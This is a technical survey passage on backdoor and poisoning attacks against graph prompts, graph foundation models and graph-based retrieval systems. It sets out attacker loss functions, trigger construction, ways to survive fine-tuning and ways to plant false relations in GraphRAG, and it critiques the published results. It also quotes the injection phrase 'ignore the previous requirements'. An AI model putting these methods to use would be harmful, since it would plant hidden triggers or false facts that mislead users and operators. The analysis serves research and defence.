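A soft prompt consists of vectors, so a reviewer can't read it for suspicious instructions as they could a written prompt. Translating each vector into the token with the nearest embedding can mislead, because the model uses the exact vector, including its difference from that token's embedding. In *Prompt Waywardness* (2022), Khashabi and colleagues found soft prompts that performed one task well while their nearest tokens described another.

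A graph soft prompt is even harder to inspect, because its vector changes with each question. To find a backdoor, a user would probably have to run the module on a subgraph that contains the trigger, without knowing what the trigger is. Accuracy tests would also probably miss the backdoor unless the test subgraphs happened to contain the trigger.

### From trained prompts to graph prompts

The first attacks of this kind involved no graphs. BadPrompt (Cai et al., 2022) showed that a trained soft prompt can carry a backdoor, which a trigger in the user's text activates. PoisonPrompt (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2024) also attacks language models that rely on trained prompts. In both cases the attacker controls the training of the prompt. SOS (2024) uses soft prompts to plant backdoors in open language models without changing the models' weights.

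Graph prompts do a similar job for GNNs and do not require a language model. They adapt a pretrained GNN to a new task while the GNN's weights stay fixed. A graph prompt is usually either a trained vector combined with the node vectors or a small trained subgraph linked to the input. A task header, often a single layer, turns the GNN's output into a class.

Attacks on graph prompts differ in what the attacker supplies. In CrossBA, which several of BadSKP's designers published in 2024, the attacker tampers with the pretrained GNN. Krait (2024) leaves the GNN unchanged and attacks the prompt. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* that Krait mainly works on prompts that take the form of a subgraph, whereas their own attack, TGPA, works on both kinds of prompt. In TGPA, the victim gets the GNN from a trusted publisher, and the attacker supplies the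 graph prompt and the task header. The attacker must also attach a small trigger subgraph to any node they want the model to misclassify.

#### Preparing for fine-tuning

Users often train a downloaded prompt further on their own clean data, which can erase a backdoor. TGPA prepares for this by training the prompt $p$ and the header's weights $\theta_\tau$ against the worst small change a user might make:

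$$\min_{p,\,\theta_\tau} \Big[ \mathcal{L}_c(p) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_b(p + \delta) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the error on clean nodes, and $\mathcal{L}_b$ is high when triggered nodes are not assigned to the attacker's class. The change $\delta$ can have any direction and a length of at most $\epsilon$. Fine-tuning that moves the prompt by less than $\epsilon$ is one such change, so the backdoor should survive it.

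Lin and colleagues tested this on three citation graphs. With the GraphPrompt prompting method, TGPA caused the model to assign 88% to 94% of triggered nodes to the attacker's class. After the researchers updated the task header on clean data, the range fell to 75% to 78%. They describe the loss as less than 5%, but their tables show a drop of 14 to 16 percentage points. The preparation still helped a great deal. On Cora, the attack success rate fell from 91% to 76% with it and from 89% to 41% without it.

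This was a mild form of fine-tuning because GraphPrompt's header has no trained weights. It stores an average vector for each class and picks the nearest, so updating it only meant adding clean nodes to the averages. Fine-tuning the prompt alone weakened the attack even less, lowering the ASR on Cora from 91% to 90%, or from 89% to 85% for the version without preparation. This is a little odd, because the formula protects against changes to the prompt, yet most of its measured benefit came when the header changed.

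### BadSKP with a tampered module

In BadSKP's trojaned setting, the attacker tunes the text of the poisoned nodes as before and then trains the weights $\theta$ of G-Retriever's GNN and projector on three losses at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \big[\alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cln}} + \gamma \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aln}}\big]$$

The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the same as in the frozen setting. The clean loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cln}}$ is the usual training error on correct answers, which keeps the module useful. The third loss prepares the backdoor for fine-tuning:

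$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aln}} = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cln}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}\big)$$

Lyu and colleagues set the three weights to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

#### Why aligned gradients help

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so a user who fine-tunes on clean data takes steps of the form $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cln}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The effect of one step on the backdoor loss is approximately

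$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta') - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cln}} \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}} \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1. If $\cos\varphi$ is −0.5, each clean step raises the backdoor loss by about 0.05 and gradually erases the backdoor. If $\cos\varphi$ is 0.5, the same step lowers the loss by 0.05, so the user strengthens the backdoor by trying to improve the module. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aln}}$ pushes $\cos\varphi$ towards 1.

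The approximation holds only for a small step from the attacker's released weights. As fine-tuning continues, both gradients change and may not stay aligned. The attacker also computes the clean gradient on their own questions, and fine-tuning on the user's questions may move the weights in a different direction. TGPA's method does not depend on the direction of the user's changes, but it protects only against small ones.

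#### Results after clean fine-tuning

Lyu and colleagues ran this test only on G-Retriever, so there are no results for GNP. The table compares the ASR of the tampered module after clean fine-tuning with the earlier results for a clean module.

| Trigger entity | Refusals: clean module | Refusals: tampered module | Irrelevant answers: clean module | Irrelevant answers: tampered module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
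| Switzerland | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Chicago | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Joe Biden | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Cornell University | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Lyu and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that gradient alignment helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Every test included poisoned nodes, which caused nearly as many refusals with a clean module as with the backdoored one, and more for Cornell. The backdoor in the weights could therefore have disappeared during fine-tuning without lowering the refusal figures much.

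Two tests that the researchers didn't run would settle the question. The first would fine-tune a clean module on the same data and then give it the same poisoned nodes. The attacker tuned the nodes' text before the weights changed, so it might work less well after fine-tuning. If so, tampering with the module would have a clear benefit. The second test would train a tampered module without $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aln}}$. The researchers also don't say how much clean data they used or how long they fine-tuned, and a backdoor would easily survive a short run.

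The tampered module was less accurate on ordinary questions. With the refusal attack, accuracy was three to seven percentage points lower than with the clean module and an untouched graph. With the irrelevant-answer attack, it was five to nine points lower for three of the entities, and for Switzerland it was 0.42 compared with 0.68. Lyu and colleagues compare the 0.42 with a no-attack figure of 0.43 from the same test, which makes the attack look harmless, but they don't explain why the 0.43 is so far below 0.68. A user who knew what accuracy to expect from G-Retriever would probably notice the drop.

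### STAG and the poisoned text encoder

*Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin et al., August 2026) presents STAG, which hides part of the attack in a text encoder. Several of the researchers also worked on TGPA. STAG targets graph foundation models, which are trained on graphs with text so they can be reused for new tasks. The experiments cover only node classification.

These models learn by matching two descriptions of the same node. A graph encoder computes one vector from the node's neighbourhood $G_i$, and a text encoder computes another from its text $T_i$. Training pulls the two together:

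$$L_{\mathrm{align}}(G_i, T_i) = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(h_\theta(G_i),\, e(T_i)\big)$$

Lin and colleagues attack three models. Two of them, GraphCLIP and G2P2, classify a node by finding the class description whose text vector is nearest to the node's graph vector. The third, GraphGPT, is more like G-Retriever because a projector passes its graph vectors to a 7-billion-parameter language model.

#### What the attacker controls

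The attacker contributes to a public graph and publishes a text encoder. The encoder's own weights are clean, but the attacker supplies it as a wrapped encoder $e_{\mathbf{p}}$, which adds a soft prompt $\mathbf{p}$ of 20 vectors before every text. The victim privately trains a graph encoder on the poisoned graph, using the wrapped encoder unchanged. The attacker can't see the graph encoder or change any labels, but can attach triggers to nodes at inference time.

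The trigger combines a fixed phrase $r$, which the attacker inserts into the node's text, with links from the node to a few planted nodes, eight in the main tests. Suppose the attacker wants to pass off learning-theory papers as neural-network papers. The wrapped encoder gives any text containing the phrase a vector close to those of neural-network papers. During training, the victim's graph encoder learns to match that vector when the planted nodes are present. An ordinary text encoder would keep the poisoned paper's text vector among those of learning-theory papers, and training would move the graph vector back there too.

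In full, the attacker looks for a soft prompt $\mathbf{p}$ and a trigger generator with weights $\theta_g$ that solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{p},\,\theta_g} \sum_i \ell\big(F(\hat{v}_i;\, \theta^*, e_{\mathbf{p}}),\, y_t\big)$$

where $\hat{v}_i$ is a node with the trigger, $F$ is the finished model's prediction, $y_t$ is the attacker's class and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The weights $\theta^*$ are those the victim will reach by training on the poisoned graph:

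$$\theta^* = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min} \Big[ \sum_{\mathrm{clean}} L_{\mathrm{align}}(G_i, T_i) + \sum_{\mathrm{poisoned}} L_{\mathrm{align}}(\hat{G}_i, T_i \oplus r) \Big]$$

Here $\hat{G}_i$ is the neighbourhood with the planted nodes, and both sums use the wrapped encoder.

#### How STAG builds the trigger

The victim's graph encoder is private, so the attacker trains a five-layer graph convolutional network as a substitute. A small network then designs planted nodes for each target that move the substitute's graph vector towards the average text vector of the attacker's class. Finally, the attacker trains the soft prompt to bring the vectors of text containing the phrase close to that average, while keeping clean text matched to clean neighbourhoods.

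STAG measures closeness as $\mathrm{sim}(a, b) = \cos(a, b) - \lVert a - b \rVert_2$. Cosine similarity alone gives $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ a perfect score of 1, but they are two units apart, and the victim's later layers might treat them differently. Subtracting the distance lowers their similarity to 1 − 2 = −1.

To make the planted nodes' text believable, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes five candidate descriptions in the style of the attacker's class, keeping key terms from the target node. STAG picks the candidate whose encoding is closest to the optimised vector. Another term in the training loss keeps the mean and variance of the number of links per node close to their original values.

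#### One-sided attacks and the main results

Lin and colleagues first tried attacks that alter only the graph or only the text. On Cora and the larger citation graph OGB-arxiv, CrossBA succeeded on 25.8% to 42.7% of triggered nodes and PoisonPrompt on 1.7% to 31.4%. Both often severely reduced the model's clean accuracy. The full results cover four graphs and three models. This table gives half of them, with ASR first and clean accuracy second.

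| Graph and model | Accuracy with no attack | CrossBA (graph only) | PoisonPrompt (text only) | STAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphCLIP | 67% | 32% / 14% | 13% / 49% | 93% / 68% |
| Cora, GraphGPT | 93% | 36% / 73% | 12% / 26% | 98% / 95% |
| Cora, G2P2 | 63% | 33% / 17% | 17% / 55% | 100% / 60% |
| CiteSeer, GraphCLIP | 65% | 61% / 69% | 10% / 65% | 92% / 64% |
| WikiCS, GraphCLIP | 59% | 77% / 60% | 5% / 59% | 100% / 57% |
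| OGB-arxiv, G2P2 | 22% | 43% / 9% | 4% / 21% | 100% / 19% |

STAG's ASR was at least 92.4% in all twelve combinations, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 percentage points.

The baselines are weak, though. Cora has seven classes, so even guessing would put 14% of nodes in the attacker's class, and PoisonPrompt's 12% to 17% there is no evidence that the attack worked. CrossBA left GraphCLIP with 14% accuracy on Cora, no better than guessing, so the adapted attack seems to have broken the model. Lin and colleagues also adapted BadCLIP, which attacks models that match images with text. It averaged only 13% although it attacks two kinds of input, so attacking both is not enough for an attack to succeed.

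The CiteSeer and WikiCS results also contradict the general claim that altering only the graph fails. CrossBA succeeded against GraphCLIP on 61% of triggered nodes in CiteSeer and 77% in WikiCS, without lowering GraphCLIP's accuracy. The preliminary test included neither graph.

Results for GraphCLIP on Cora support the proposed explanation, at least in that case. Lin and colleagues counted how often a triggered node's graph vector lay closer to the attacker's class than to the node's true class. This happened for 6% of nodes with the graph trigger alone, 5% with the text trigger alone and 97% with STAG. The figure was also 6% for a cleanly trained model. Removing either half of STAG's training objective substantially lowered the ASR on CiteSeer and OGB-arxiv, and removing the graph half lowered it more.

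#### How hidden is the trigger?

On Cora, the planted text had a perplexity of 58, compared with 53 for genuine text. (Lower perplexity means that a text is more predictable to a language model.) ONION, a detector that removes words that make a text less predictable, removed none of the trigger words. Without the part of the training that steers the planted nodes towards the attacker's class, perplexity rose above 20,000. That variant probably also omitted the step where a language model writes the text, since any candidate text the model wrote should be readable.

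Lin and colleagues then tried three defences and averaged the results over the three models. Prune deletes links between nodes with dissimilar text. An outlier detector removes the 3% of nodes that look most unusual, and DOMINANT removes the 3% of links that fit the graph's structure worst. STAG's ASR stayed at 95% or higher throughout, while CrossBA's fell from 35% to 12% under DOMINANT on OGB-arxiv.

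The outlier test is less informative because so many nodes were poisoned. Lin and colleagues poisoned 40% of nodes by default. If this means 40% of Cora's roughly 1,625 training papers, the attacker targeted 650 papers and added 5,200 nodes to a graph of 2,708. The detector would then remove about 237 of the 7,908 nodes. Even if it made no mistakes, it would leave at least 413 of the 650 triggers untouched. They report that the ASR was also high with 10% of nodes poisoned, but on the same reading that still means about 1,300 planted nodes.

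A curator might notice if a graph tripled in size. STAG also gives all the planted nodes around a target identical text, so a search for duplicates, which none of the three defences includes, would find them immediately.

The victim could also take the text encoder from its original publisher. The attacker would then lose the soft prompt and be left with something close to the graph-only trigger, which had almost no effect on GraphCLIP's vectors for Cora. CrossBA's results on CiteSeer and WikiCS suggest that this wouldn't always stop the attack.

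### The dual-trigger attack

Xue and colleagues' attack, from October 2025, also combines text with links, but here the victim downloads GraphCLIP from a trusted source and only a task-specific prompt from the attacker. This prompt is a single vector that the system adds to the features of every node. The attacker trains it on a few labelled examples per class, some of which contain triggers.

For the text trigger, a language model rewrites the target node's description to favour the attacker's chosen class while supposedly keeping its meaning. For the graph trigger, the attacker links the target to one or three nodes with text taken from elsewhere in the graph, so the planted text is genuine. With a single node, the trigger can be as small as one false link.

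With five clean examples per class and three trigger nodes, the attack success rate was 94% on both Cora and CiteSeer, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. With one trigger node, the success rate was 84% on Cora and 79% on CiteSeer. The attack also worked on a graph not used for training. After Xue and colleagues matched the labels of the two datasets, the model used a prompt trained on Cora and assigned 89% of triggered CiteSeer nodes to the attacker's class.

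Across the versions tested, the text trigger improved the attack success rate by less than 4% and sometimes lowered it slightly. The rewritten text was also less faithful to the original than the researchers suggest. They rely on an automatic similarity score, which averaged about 97%, but in one of their examples the rewritten abstract describes a sequence alignment paper as using case-based reasoning, the attacker's target class, which the original abstract doesn't mention. A text-only classifier assigned up to 39% of the rewritten Cora papers to the attacker's class, so some of the misclassification may simply reflect the new text's content.

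#### Graph-only triggers can be enough

The results for G2P2 conflict with STAG's premise that an attack must coordinate both sides. Xue and colleagues adapted UGBA, an older attack that alters only the graph, to G2P2. It succeeded on at least 95% of triggered nodes across three graphs and lowered clean accuracy by one to five points. In the STAG experiments, CrossBA had a success rate of only 33% on Cora with the same model.

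The likely reason is who does the training. In Xue and colleagues' test, the attacker trains the prompt on triggered nodes that already carry the attacker's label, so no training signal ties those nodes to their original text. In STAG's setting, the victim trains the graph encoder and the attacker can't change labels. Coordination may matter only in STAG's setting.

#### Survival after fine-tuning

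Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored prompt on ten clean examples per class, or about 70 papers for Cora. They also tested a hardened version, in which the attacker adds random noise to the prompt and randomly deletes nodes and links during training. The table shows their results beside TGPA's.

| Attack and graph | What the user fine-tunes | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGPA without preparation, Cora | Task header | 89% | 41% |
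| TGPA, Cora | Task header | 91% | 76% |
| Dual-trigger, Cora | Prompt | 93% | 56% |
| Dual-trigger, hardened, Cora | Prompt | 99% | 73% |
| Dual-trigger, CiteSeer | Prompt | 95% | 50% |
| Dual-trigger, hardened, CiteSeer | Prompt | 99.7% | 89% |

The hardened figures are for the noise level that best survived fine-tuning. The tests use different models and prompts, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks. They do show that fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data can remove much of a backdoor that the attacker hasn't hardened against it, and that hardening prevents a good part of that loss. The same comparison is missing for BadSKP, so no one can tell whether gradient alignment works as well.

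### From classifying nodes to answering questions

Neither STAG nor the dual-trigger attack has been shown to change an answer drawn from a knowledge graph. Both succeed by moving a node into one of a few fixed classes whose positions in the vector space are known, whereas a false answer has no position known in advance.

STAG also depends on the victim training its graph encoder to match graph vectors to text vectors that the attacker has shifted, which is how the backdoor enters the encoder. G-Retriever's GNN and projector learn from correct answers instead, so shifted text vectors alone wouldn't teach them a false association. An attacker could still supply G-Retriever with a wrapped text encoder, and the phrase might then change which nodes the system retrieves or change the soft prompt directly.

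The closest evidence comes from GraphGPT, which passes graph vectors through a projector to a language model. STAG succeeded on 94% to 100% of triggered nodes in that model, but the task was still classification into fixed classes. Lin and colleagues list retrieval-augmented generation with graphs as future work.

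## Poisoning systems that combine graph, vector and keyword search

A poisoned node or document can affect an answer only if the system retrieves it, and the BadSKP experiments did not test retrieval. Some systems run more than one kind of search to decide what to retrieve.

In document search, "hybrid retrieval" usually means scoring every document twice, once by its words and once by its vector. In graph search, it can mean using a vector search to find a few starting entities, called seeds, and then following links from them. LightRAG, an open-source system, combines vector and graph search. Adding a second search might protect a system by returning different results from the first, or expose it by giving the attacker a second search to attack. The effect depends largely on how the system combines the results.

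### Mixing keyword and vector scores

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the question and usually gives rare words more weight. Vector search compares embeddings instead, so it can find a relevant document that uses different words. A hybrid system can scale both scores to run from 0 to 1 and mix them:

$$s(d) = \alpha \, v(d) + (1 - \alpha) \, k(d)$$

Here $v(d)$ is the vector score of document $d$, $k(d)$ is its keyword score, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the vector score.

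Suppose an attacker optimizes a poisoned document only for vector search, giving it a vector score of 1.0 but a keyword score of 0.1. A legitimate document on the same subject has a vector score of 0.8 and a keyword score of 0.9.

| Document | Vector score | Keyword score | Mixed score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Poisoned, tuned for its vector | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
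| Poisoned, tuned for both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

The poisoned document ranks higher on vectors alone but clearly lower at equal weights. With its current keyword score, it ranks higher only if $\alpha$ is above 0.8. At equal weights, the attacker would have to raise that keyword score above 0.7. A keyword score of 0.8, for example, would put the poisoned document ahead by 0.90 to 0.85.

Raising the keyword score can be very easy. PoisonedRAG (2024), a common baseline in this research, plants short texts that state a false answer to a chosen question. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs no access to the retriever. The attacker puts the question itself in front of each text, which should raise both the keyword and vector scores. Adding keyword search is therefore a better defence against text tuned only for its vector, which may share few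 words with the question, than against this attack. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) includes a joint attack on both scores.

Some systems give the model the top few results from each search without mixing the scores. A poisoned document then has to rank near the top in only one search, so the document in the example would reach the model despite its keyword score of 0.1. Adding a second search can therefore make poisoning easier in these systems, even though it can make poisoning harder in systems that mix scores.

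### Vectors near the centre of a collection

The attacker doesn't always need to know the question. The Black-Hole attack (2026) places vectors near the centre of a collection, and the system then retrieves them for most questions.

A simplified calculation shows why the centre is a good place for a planted vector. Suppose every vector has length 1 and the average cosine similarity between any two, including a question and a document, is $\rho$. The average of a large number of these vectors then has a length of about $\sqrt{\rho}$, and its cosine similarity to a typical question is about

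$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, a typical document has a similarity of 0.3 to the question, while a vector planted at the centre has a similarity of about 0.55. A system that retrieves five documents will include the planted vector unless at least five genuine documents match the question unusually well, scoring above 0.55, so questions that the collection covers poorly are the most vulnerable.

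An attacker who can write to the vector database can insert such a vector directly, but one who can only add text has to find wording that encodes close to the centre. BadSKP faces the same problem with its node vectors. Mixing in a keyword score should help against this attack, because one short document can't contain the words of most questions.

A central vector could also affect graph retrieval. G-Retriever ranks nodes by cosine similarity, so a planted node near the centre might enter the subgraphs, and then the soft prompts, for many unrelated questions. The soft-prompt experiments described so far do not test this.

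### How an error in the seeds spreads

When a graph search starts from the results of a vector search, it inherits their errors, and a wrong entity does more damage the more links it has. Suppose a system picks three entities as starting points, or seeds, for a question about Cornell's newspapers. Two are right and have five links each, while the third is wrong and has thirty. After one step, the wrong seed supplies 30 of the 40 facts collected, or 75%.

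Links can also repair an error. If the system misses Cornell but finds the Cornell Daily Sun, one step along the graph leads back to the university. The experiments in *GraphRAG-LTM* show some of this effect. The main system tested retrieves ten passages as seeds, collects the triples extracted from them, expands through the graph and selects ten passages for the model. The attacker replaces up to five words in the user's question so that the passages retrieved by the original question drop in the ranking. This is an evasion attack, because the stored data stays clean at this stage.

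The researchers tested three levels of attacker access and measured answer F1, which scores the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. In one test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, F1 was 52.3% without an attack. It fell to 37.6% when the attacker could see only the rankings and to 26.2% when the attacker could also use the retriever's gradients. At the third level, the attacker also deleted 5% of the triples in the graph assembled for each question, choosing links that connect the main entities of different documents, and F1 fell to 23.7%.

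A separate test measured how well the system found the supporting facts, using a different retriever called BGE:

| Attack | Retrieval F1 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | – |
| Question edits, rankings only | 37.9% | 0.4 |
| Deleted links only | 37.0% | 1.3 |
| Both | 31.3% | 7.0 |

The combined loss is about four times the sum of the separate losses. The researchers suggest that graph expansion can recover relevant facts when the first search returns slightly shifted seeds, but not when the connecting links have been deleted.

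The retrieval figures don't fully explain the worse answers, because the rankings-only attack reduced answer quality while barely changing which supporting facts the system found. If the language model also received the edited question, it may sometimes have correctly answered a slightly different question. Giving the model the original question with the facts retrieved for the edited one would separate the effect of changed retrieval from the effect of the changed question. The attacker also needs a way to change another person's question before it reaches the system, which is different from being able to edit a public database.

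### Why attacks on document retrieval weaken

GraphRAG is a Microsoft system that builds a knowledge graph from documents, and researchers also use the name for similar systems. A language model extracts entities and relations from short pieces of the documents and writes a description of each. The system then groups closely linked entities into communities, and the model summarises each community.

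GraphRAG answers specific questions with local search, which picks the entities whose descriptions are closest to the question's vector, then collects their relations, the summaries of their communities and some of the original text. Relations between two selected entities rank above those that involve only one, and within each group, relations between well-connected entities rank higher. For broad questions, GraphRAG uses global search, which compares the question with the community summaries instead.

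Liang and colleagues give two reasons why this process weakens PoisonedRAG. The extracting model may omit the false claim, or extract the genuine one instead when both appear in the same piece of text. If the false claim does enter the graph, it often leads to an entity with few links, so its relation ranks low. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) was 88.4% on ordinary RAG, compared with 57.6% and 59.6% on the graph systems GraphRAG and LightRAG.

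*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that an instruction such as "ignore the previous requirements" contains no meaningful entities or relations, so it shouldn't enter the graph. This protection applies only when software extracts the graph from documents, so it doesn't stop an attacker who can edit node text directly, as BadSKP assumes. The protection is also incomplete in GraphRAG, because local search passes some original text to the model along with the extracted facts.

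### One false relation for several questions

Liang and colleagues designed GRAGPoison to target facts in the graph that several questions depend on, whereas PoisonedRAG needs separate text for each question. For example, "Who edits Cornell's newspaper?" and "Where does Cornell's newspaper have its office?" both require the system to know which newspaper belongs to Cornell. If the attacker replaces that newspaper with another, the system will answer both questions incorrectly.

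The attacker cannot see the graph or the clean documents, so they use a language model to infer which facts each question probably needs. A greedy algorithm then picks the relation that covers the most questions, removes those questions and repeats until all are covered. For each chosen relation, the attacker plants a competing one that starts at the same entity but leads to a different entity of the same type.

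The planted text presents the false relation as a later change with a plausible cause, so it does not openly contradict the original documents. The attacker then adds supporting entities linked to both ends of the false relation. These give the false entity more links and fill its community with entities relevant to the question, so both the relation and the community summary rank higher.

The table compares the ASR of the two attacks, with GPT-4o writing the planted text.

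| Question set | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

GRAGPoison succeeds against graph-based RAG about as often as PoisonedRAG does against ordinary RAG. In these tests, building a graph protected the system only against attackers who didn't take the graph into account. The often-quoted 98% success rate comes from tests in which the attacker knew the graph.

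Each planted relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, and GRAGPoison needed 16% to 32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG. The reduction depends on how many of the target questions share a fact. The supporting entities had the largest effect on the ASR, raising it by 40 to 60 percentage points when their number went from none to three. Removing the claim that the change happened later lowered the ASR by 18 points on average.

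These rates count any wrong answer as a success, and Liang and colleagues don't report how often GraphRAG gets the same questions wrong without an attack. In a stricter test, which counted only the attacker's chosen answer as a success, GRAGPoison still scored between 74% and 95%. But PoisonedRAG's four figures are the same in both tests, which would mean that every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted. The researchers may have reused one set of results, so the comparison in the table is less certain.

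Rewording the questions hardly helped, since a paraphrased question is still about the same entities. Attaching a trust rating to each piece of text, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones, worked much better. It lowered the attack success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the researchers already knew which text was poisoned. The result shows that the model uses correct ratings, but an operator would still need a way to assign them.

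### A forged history

KEPo, an attack by Chen, Li and colleagues, extends the idea of a later change into a full history. The attacker asks the system the target question, takes the correct fact from its answer and invents a series of dated events leading from it to the false one. A second invented passage describes how the true fact came about. The true fact, placed between these two histories, connects the planted text to the existing graph, and the dates make the false fact look current.

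The argument for this design uses conditional perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text $Y$ is after a text $X$:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in $Y$. Suppose a bare false statement has 10 tokens and a probability of $10^{-20}$ given the true fact. Its conditional perplexity is $10^{20/10} = 100$. Now suppose the attacker puts a 10-token story in between. The story has a probability of $10^{-15}$, and the false statement is nearly certain once the model has read it. The 20 tokens together then have a perplexity of $10^{15/20}$, or about 5.6.

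The fall in perplexity depends on the assumption that a good story makes the false statement almost certain. GraphRAG also doesn't rank facts by perplexity, so lower perplexity can help the attack only indirectly, for example if the extracting model connects smoother text to the right entities. The measured results are better evidence than the derivation. On a set of questions about stories, removing both invented passages lowered the attack success rate on LightRAG's local search from 63.3% to 36.6%.

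Chen, Li and colleagues also tested the earlier attacks. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer supported the attacker's false answer, and averaged the results over three question sets.

| System | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
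| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

Global search was harder to poison, probably because a few planted passages make up only a small part of a community summary. A version of KEPo that links the planted passages for several questions improved the results by only about one or two percentage points.

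Some of these successes may be mistakes that the system would have made without the attack, so the researchers also calculated success rates using only questions that it had answered correctly beforehand. On GraphRAG's local search, this lowered KEPo's rate from 72.2% to 63.1% and GRAGPoison's from 53.8% to 48.6%.

GRAGPoison did much worse here than in its designers' tests. The gap was modest on MuSiQue (80.2% compared with 89.2%), but GRAGPoison reached only 28.7% on a set of medical questions. Those questions may share fewer relations, which would remove much of its advantage. CorruptRAG, an attack built for ordinary document retrieval, had a higher average than GRAGPoison on every graph system in the table, though only by 0.3 points on GraphRAG's local search. An attack designed for graphs therefore doesn't necessarily beat a well-written document attack.

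The study of LightRAG and construction regulations compares attacks using the same corpus and budget, which avoids one source of such disagreements. It also proposes a defence.

### Changing a few words of the source

An attacker may not need to add documents. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes words in existing text before GraphRAG builds its graph from it, much as someone might edit a Wikipedia page.

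Their targeted attack, TKPA, looks for a community in which a small edit should have a large effect. It scores each community that contains the target entity by

$$V = \frac{(1 + D)(1 + C)}{\log(1 + L)}$$

where $D$ is the entity's number of links within the community, $C$ measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other entities, and $L$ is the length of the community's summary. A high score means that the entity is central and the summary is short. The attacker then finds the passages behind the entity and its neighbours, ranks them by their importance in the graph, relevance to the question and emotional tone, and has a language model rewrite the best few.

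On *The Little Prince*, TKPA succeeded 93.1% of the time, compared with 71.5% for PoisonedRAG. The smallest attack that appears to have succeeded changed 48 words out of 94,496, but the average was 155. For two Wikipedia pages about financial crises, the averages were 325 and 334 words. The sample was small, with 20 to 30 questions per document. A rate of 93.1% fits 27 successes out of 29, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 78% to 98%.

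TKPA also seems to need more access than Wen and colleagues suggest. They assume the attacker cannot see the constructed graph, but the formula uses the entity's position in that graph. An attacker could build a similar graph from a public document, though its communities might differ from those in the target system's graph. Chen, Li and colleagues left TKPA out of their comparison because it requires full access to the database.

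The second attack, UKPA, is meant to damage the whole graph. It targets pronouns and other expressions that refer back to an entity. An edit can make it unclear that "the university" is Cornell without making any sentence false. The extracting model may then create a second entity and attach the newspaper to it, so retrieval for a question about Cornell's newspapers starts from a node without the relevant link.

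UKPA changed 60 words in a Wikipedia page of 134,072 words and 32 words in *The Little Prince*. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy only to 85% on both systems, so the choice of words mattered. The test used few questions, so the fall on GraphRAG could be from 19 correct answers out of 20 to 10.

The damage to the graph itself is harder to judge. After the attack on the Wikipedia page, GraphRAG's new graph kept only 56% of the original entities and 28% of the original links, although the total number of each hardly changed. But a language model may extract different entities each time it reads the same text. Wen and colleagues don't report how much the graph changes when the system builds it twice from clean text, so some of the apparent damage may be normal variation.

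### Altering the finished index

The remaining target is the material that GraphRAG computes from the graph and stores for later searches. In *Hop-Decayed Influence* (Park, Le and Cooper, 2026), the attacker alters this material after the system has built its index. The attacker can rewrite summaries, add misleading links or change the stored scores that rank entities, but cannot change the source documents. The attack requires write access to the operator's database, which an insider or an intruder might have but an ordinary contributor would not.

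The attacker starts with a list of likely questions and chooses the nodes that affect the most of them:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(v) = \sum_{q} \sum_{s \in \mathrm{Seeds}(q)} \lambda^{d(s,v)}$$

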